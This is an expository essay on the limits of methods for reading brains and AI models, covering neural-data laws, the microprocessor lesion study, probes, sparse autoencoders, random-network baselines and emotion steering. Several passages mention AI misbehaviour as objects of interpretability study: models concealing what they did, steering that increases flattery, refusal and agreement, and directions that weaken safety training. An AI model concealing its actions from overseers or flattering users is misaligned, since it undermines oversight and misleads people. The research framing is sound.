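If a test misses an aware patient, doctors and family may withdraw life support or talk over someone who can hear them. A false positive can give a family false hope and may prolong treatment that the patient would not have wanted. These harms are serious, but doctors can repeat the test and watch for other signs of awareness. A false positive can send a suspect to prison, and a jury may give a brain scan more weight than it deserves. A 5% error rate that looks acceptable in a clinic would be alarming if police tested many people, most of them innocent.

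### Laws on neural data

Companies are now collecting brain recordings from people who are neither patients nor suspects. The Huxiu article describes EEG headsets that track the attention of office workers and warn lorry drivers when they are tired. BrainCo supplied headbands to primary schools in China. Teachers could see the attention data, but the children and their parents couldn't. The project ended after press coverage. Several governments have responded with rules on neural data.

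| Rule | What it requires | Present capability it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution, as amended in 2021 | The law must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it | Recording or altering brain activity, including with consumer headsets |
| Colorado, 2024 | Companies need consent to process neural data that they use, or intend to use, to identify people | Recognising a person from brain recordings |
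| California, 2024 | Consumers can limit how companies use their neural data | Storing, sharing and selling recordings from consumer devices |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Advises governments on consent, children and workplaces, without binding them | Tracking attention, tiredness and mood at work or school |
| Connecticut, passed in 2025 to take effect in July 2026 | Adds neural data to the sensitive data that companies need consent to process | Collecting recordings from consumer devices |

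Chile's amendment has already affected a court case. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, bought a headset from Emotiv and complained about how Emotiv stored his data. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to examine the device. The case was about who controlled his data, so nobody had to show that Emotiv could read his thoughts.

The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and others argue that people need specific rights over their brain data, including a right to mental privacy. One reason is how companies handle the data. A Neurorights Foundation survey of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies, reported by Huxiu, found that all but one had unrestricted access to users' brain data and two-thirds could share it with others. Another reason is that people can't know what they are giving away, as with the silent-film scans that helped the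 Texas group decode language. Technical safeguards such as the keyword lock don't restrain whoever holds the recordings, so the law has to do that.

Critics doubt that brain data deserve special treatment. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argues that existing rights to privacy and freedom of thought can cover the new cases, and that adding new rights may weaken the old ones. Consumer headsets can't decode thoughts today, as the Huxiu article acknowledges, and someone's search history probably reveals more about their worries than an hour of EEG from a headband. California's neural data rule doesn't cover what a company infers from other kinds of data, such as a user's mood guessed from typing or eye movements, even if the guess is more accurate than one from EEG.

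This seems a good reason to regulate what companies infer and how they use it, whatever the sensor, but it is a weaker reason to leave brain recordings unprotected in the meantime. Requiring consent before companies store or sell the recordings would burden honest companies little, provided the rules still allow medical devices and research.

The American laws protect consumers from companies and would not have stopped a police test like the one in Dubai. Suspects have to rely instead on the rules about evidence and interrogation. The American judges excluded Semrau's scans because the method was unreliable and because of how his lawyers had obtained them, so their ruling will protect suspects less if the technology improves. The Indian ruling would still apply to a perfectly accurate test, because it is about compulsion.

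## The same methods applied to a microprocessor and to AI models

Nobody can check a brain map against a complete account of how the brain works, because no such account exists. Engineers do have a complete account of how a computer chip works, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran common neuroscience analyses on a chip and compared the results with its known design. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have since run into many of the same problems, even though they can inspect and change every part of a network.

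### Three games on one chip

The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, an early Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed one under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). Their wiring diagram was good enough to simulate the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

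The chip works in a repeating cycle. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers held in small stores called registers, and its control circuits switch on the parts needed to carry it out. The chip then saves the result and reads the next instruction. A successful analysis would have revealed something like this cycle.

For the lesion study, the researchers forced one transistor at a time into the "on" state and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. All three games failed for 1,560 of the transistors, two failed for another 200, and only one failed for another 186. Those 186 perform simple operations that any program can use, such as a step in adding two numbers, but the usual logic of lesion studies would label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". If Pitfall were the only one of the three games that subtracted before drawing a frame, a fault in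 the subtraction circuit would stop Pitfall and not the other two, but it would also stop any untested game that starts with a subtraction. A transistor stuck on also sends a false signal to its neighbours, so a game may fail even if it never needed that transistor's normal output.

Jonas and Kording then counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, much as some neurons are tuned to the angle of an edge. But the five transistors shown in the paper have no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably reflects the stage of the game. If a dark title screen is followed by a bright playing field, any transistor that switches on more often during the second stage will appear to be tuned to bright pixels.

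Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. Most pairs in a sample of 64 were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was badly wrong about how many would be active together. This can happen in very simple circuits. Suppose two switches are each on half the time, independently and at random, and a third is on when exactly one of them is on. Every pair looks unrelated, although any two switches completely determine the third. Recordings from neurons show a similar mixture of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. In the chip, this pattern didn't reveal what the circuit computes.

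The analyses did find some real structure. Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in patches of the chip, much as fMRI averages over neurons, and tested whether the past activity of one patch helped predict the activity of another. The test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the control circuits that work independently. Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The researchers could identify these because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare them with, and nobody has such a list for the brain.

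### Whether a chip is a fair stand-in for a brain

One obvious objection to the comparison is that brains are very different from chips. Neurons are noisy and slow, work in parallel on a huge scale, and typically have thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. The brain also evolved over a very long time, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Jonas and Kording accept these points and advise caution about generalising, but they reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one kind of transistor, no randomness and no hidden parts.

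The 6502 sends nearly every program through the same few circuits, one instruction at a time, so no transistor is specific to one game. Parts of the brain are more specialised, and damage to the visual cortex affects sight far more than speech. Lesions and tuning may therefore be more informative in brains than on the chip. Jonas and Kording concede that this is arguable, though they suspect that brain regions look more uniform than they are.

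The experiments were also crude, because starting up a video game involves many kinds of computation at once, and a good neuroscientist would try to isolate one. The two researchers agree that lesions would have been more useful if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Their results are a warning about how people interpret these methods, not an estimate of how often these methods give misleading results in real brains. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that lesions, tuning and correlations will explain a system by themselves once there is enough data.

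An artificial neural network is a closer stand-in for the brain than a microprocessor is. It learns from examples, without an engineer deciding what each unit will do, and it spreads information over many units working in parallel.

### Reading a model with a probe

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from these numbers, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum and converts it to a probability:

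p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights the probe learns, and b is a constant. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is 82%.

A probe decodes information from a model's activations, as a classifier does from brain scans, and its success likewise shows only that the information is present. Suppose two activations both rise whenever a sentence is in the past tense, but the later layers use only one. A probe that reads the other will identify the tense correctly every time, even though changing that activation would not affect the model's output. As with brain regions, only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information.

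A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Each word produces distinctive activations, so a flexible probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun without relying on the model's knowledge of grammar. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "table" might always be a 4, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, a probe can score well on them only by memorising words. A score of 97% on parts of speech would be weak evidence that the model encodes grammar if the probe also got 95% of the arbitrary labels right, and much stronger evidence if it got only 60% right. The synthetic-signal controls for MEG decoders use the same idea.

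### Plausible features in random networks

Probes can find only properties that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidates. The method is a response to a problem that also turned up in the hippocampus, where single neurons responded to several unrelated words. Single units in artificial networks often do the same. Researchers therefore look for features that are spread over many units, on the assumption that only a few are active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard formula:

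h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the activations, and each z is the strength of that feature for the current token. The list of features is many times longer than the list of activations, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. In the basic version, training makes the following sum as small as possible, where ĥ is the reconstruction of h and λ sets how strongly to penalise active features:

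‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

To label a feature, researchers collect passages in which it is active and have another language model describe what the passages have in common, for example "legal terms". They then score the description by how well it predicts where else the feature is active.

Autoencoders can score well even on a network that has learned nothing, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an autoencoder has found concepts the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned weights of Pythia, a family of open language models, with random numbers, which left networks that couldn't produce sensible text. In many settings, autoencoders trained on the activations of these random networks scored about as well as those trained on the real models. The scores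 did separate random from trained networks fairly well in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

One possible reason is that the structure comes from the text. Most words are rare, so the input is already sparse, and even a random network can preserve some information about each word. Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature description such as "the word *bank*" can therefore be accurate and score well without showing that the network has learned anything.

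Korznikov and colleagues instead made parts of the autoencoder random. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, packed into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were nearly all among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9%, so the method can work under favourable conditions.

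They then used activations from a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
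| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising, because editing is an intervention and should be a stricter test. But the "partly random" autoencoders could still learn a good deal. In the least restricted version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) could change, and the other components trained normally. The results show that these four scores can't establish that an autoencoder has found a network's real features, though some trained autoencoders may have.

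### The dead salmon test for AI models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from the dead fish whose scan appeared to show brain activity, and argues that research on AI models needs a similar re-examination of its methods. In a small demonstration, a probe applied to a language model with random weights could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. Random weights still give each word its own pattern, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

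The paper's first remedy is to stop comparing probes with guessing and compare them with the same probe on random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the test doesn't take many. Three examples, each with 100 random networks, show how much the comparison matters:

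- For the mood of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, easily beat guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random versions.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, probes on Pythia could account for about 45% of the variation using only the embeddings that enter the first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was clearly significant.

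These results mean that the probe's success is no evidence that BERT computes mood, since the probe could succeed from the words alone. BERT may still contain information about mood. The choice of random network also affects what the comparison measures. In the geography test, the embeddings kept their learned values, so the comparison measured what the later layers add. The embeddings already contained some knowledge of where places are, which the model had also learned.

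But random networks expose only the simplest false findings. The paper mainly argues that many questions about networks have no unique answer, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. It recommends that researchers state which behaviour they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they would accept, and how they measure the fit. They should then report every explanation that fits and how uncertain the result is.

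The paper argues that most of the fixes so far, such as restricted probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that people introduced one at a time. This is its reply to researchers who would object that better methods will solve the problem without so much statistics. The reply seems right for the false positives, but it is less clear how far researchers can follow the advice about rival explanations. Listing every explanation that fits is easy for a toy circuit and probably impossible for a large model.

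### From a signal to a mechanism

A real signal is only the start of an explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the questions researchers must answer to get from a signal to a mechanism: whether a single unit, a feature or a whole population is the right thing to study; whether the system uses the information; what each component does; how the components work together; and what stays the same when the model, task or training run changes. Each answer also depends on how the researchers took their measurements.

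The paper gives examples from both brains and models. Researchers can decode visual categories from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see. Language models can also encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

Intervening on a system can also mislead researchers about how much each part contributes. When they briefly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately stops singing properly, but if they permanently destroy the region, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts regions further along, so the immediate effect exaggerates the silenced region's contribution. In AI models, disabling a component can make it seem less important than it was, because later components may partly take over.

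A series of interventions can reveal how parts work together. In mice preparing a movement, researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, and its planning activity soon returned. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not return before it was time to move. Either side can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would have suggested that the area hardly mattered.

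These principles are a good guide to what a result leaves open, though Hu and colleagues offer no new experiment to show that researchers who follow them reach better conclusions. The missing steps mattered in at least one case, which Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) cite in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. Researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model without working out what happens there, and the location alone did not mean that editing those layers was an effective way to change the facts.

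### Steering a model's emotional tone

Emotion is a good test of how much interventions can add to an explanation. Researchers can find a direction for an emotion by averaging a model's activations for texts that express it and subtracting the average for other texts. Researchers used the same kind of subtraction to isolate the motor-intent dimension in people with speech implants. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted such directions from two open models and found that the main difference among them followed valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, with correlations peaking at 0.76 and 0.83. This shows that the directions are arranged in a familiar way, but not that the models use them.

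As *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an accurate emotion probe doesn't guarantee that pushing the activations along its direction will change the emotion in the text. To find out, researchers use steering, which adds the direction v to the activations while the model is writing, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) used a small trained module to shift a model's activations towards a chosen emotion as the model rewrote a text, and reports large effects in several languages. The average shift towards the target emotion was roughly 50% in Hindi, the language with the weakest effect, and over 80% for German theatre texts. Steering doesn't seem to require a large model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that it changed the behaviour of every model tested,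 from 124 million to 3 billion parameters.

Changing the tone of a text is a fairly easy test, because the direction came from emotional texts. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* also measured behaviour that isn't obviously emotional. It found two axes, one for pleasantness and one for arousal, that matched people's ratings of 44,728 words. Steering three models along these axes changed how often they refused requests and how readily they flattered or agreed with the user. Steering can damage a model's behaviour in general, and in other work even harmless-looking directions have weakened safety training. Such damage is unlikely to explain these results, because steering could increase or decrease both behaviours.

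The paper suggests that the effects come about through vocabulary. If so, steering might make words such as "sorry" or "unfortunately" more likely, and a refusal would often follow from those words. Steering would then have a causal effect that doesn't involve emotion.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, offers another alternative. A direction labelled "desperation" may represent a situation in which few options remain. People often describe such situations in desperate language, so the two occur together in the training text, and steering along the emotion direction would also shift the model's representation of the situation. Both accounts therefore predict that steering works, but their predictions differ when the situation or the emotion is present without the other. Peiris proposes running emotion probes on recorded episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview,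 a model from Anthropic, concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had already analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders. If features for concealment are active while the emotion readings stay flat, emotion directions are missing part of what drives the behaviour. The situational account needs predictions made in advance as much as the emotional one does, because researchers could probably find a situation to match almost any result after the fact.

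Anthropic researchers found directions for emotion concepts in one of the company's models and concluded that it had "functional emotions". Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to calling this emotion. In people, emotions help to interpret a situation and then reorganise how the mind works. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see some evidence of interpretation in models but not of reorganisation, and they think the directions represent concepts of emotions rather than emotions themselves. They also note that brain activity for the same emotion varies between people and occasions, whereas the model has a single consistent direction for fear.

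The point about consistency is weaker than it looks, because averaging over many texts always produces a single direction, however much the individual cases vary. The point about reorganisation is stronger, but researchers could test it. In standard language models, the weight each token gives to earlier ones depends on the activations, so steering might well narrow a model's attention measurably. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept lasting changes of this kind across several processes as evidence of emotion, even without a body or conscious feeling.

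The steering experiments can't show that a model feels anything. They measure what the model writes and chooses, and a system that represented sadness well enough to write about it could produce the same results without feeling sad. With people, researchers can link brain activity to feelings that volunteers report. A model's reports are weaker evidence, because it learned to write from people's descriptions of their own feelings, and steering can change what it writes. The studies also don't test empathy. A direction that tracks a user's distress would correspond to understanding another person's feeling, which in people is separate from sharing it or caring about it.

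### What full access changes

These experiments would be impossible in a human brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls AI research fortunate because researchers can inspect the whole system, make any intervention, and build random networks for comparison.

| | Human brain | AI model with available weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A few hundred cells, or averages over many more | Every activation at every step |
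| Repeating a trial | The response varies, and the person may remember the first trial | The same input gives practically the same activations |
| Intervening | Injury, drugs or stimulation, with limited precision | A change to any activation, which researchers can undo exactly |
| System for comparison | Other people or animals | A copy with random weights |

Three limits of neuroimaging largely disappear in AI models. Measurement noise is negligible, so researchers don't need to average responses to five viewings of a video to get a clear signal. They can record every activation, so they don't have to choose where to put electrodes or guess what the million neurons in a voxel are doing. They can also intervene quickly, changing one activation, rerunning the sentence, restoring the original value and changing another, thousands of times in an afternoon.

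Researchers can still test only a sample of possible inputs. A feature that seems to mean "legal terms" in a million sentences may respond to something else in the next million, just as a cell that responds only to one actress in a set of a hundred pictures may also respond to people who weren't shown. Researchers can run far more text through a model than a patient could read, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Also, only people who have the weights have full access to a model. Peiris could propose the test on Claude but needed Anthropic to run it.

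### What full access leaves unsolved

Even with perfect recordings, researchers still have to choose which concepts to look for. Suppose an emotion probe reads only the first of a model's two activations, and concealing a mistake changes only the second. The probe's output would stay the same, and anyone relying on that probe alone would conclude that nothing had happened. Brain researchers face the same problem when they look for "empathy" or "aversion", because the brain may not divide its processes into those categories.

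Distributed codes are still hard to break down into parts. The same plane can be described with axes along (1, 0) and (0, 1), or along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and neither pair is more correct. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders trained separately on the same model learned different features that covered much the same space. A claim about the whole space may therefore be reliable even if the individual features are partly a product of the method. Similarly, in the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what an animal was doing after excluding the most selective neurons.

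The hardest remaining problem is that several explanations can fit the same data, including data from interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny circuit in which two parts, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off either part leaves the output correct because the other still copies the input. Researchers who lesioned one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, while a search for the smallest circuit that does the job would find A alone or B alone, with no reason to prefer one.

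A different intervention shows that both parts matter. When the input is 0, forcing either A or B alone to 1 makes the output 1, and only an explanation that includes both parts predicts both results. But the researcher had to know which intervention to try. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three, and some parts may back each other up only for certain inputs. Even with complete access, nobody can test every combination, and the paper treats finding the informative ones in a large network as an open problem.
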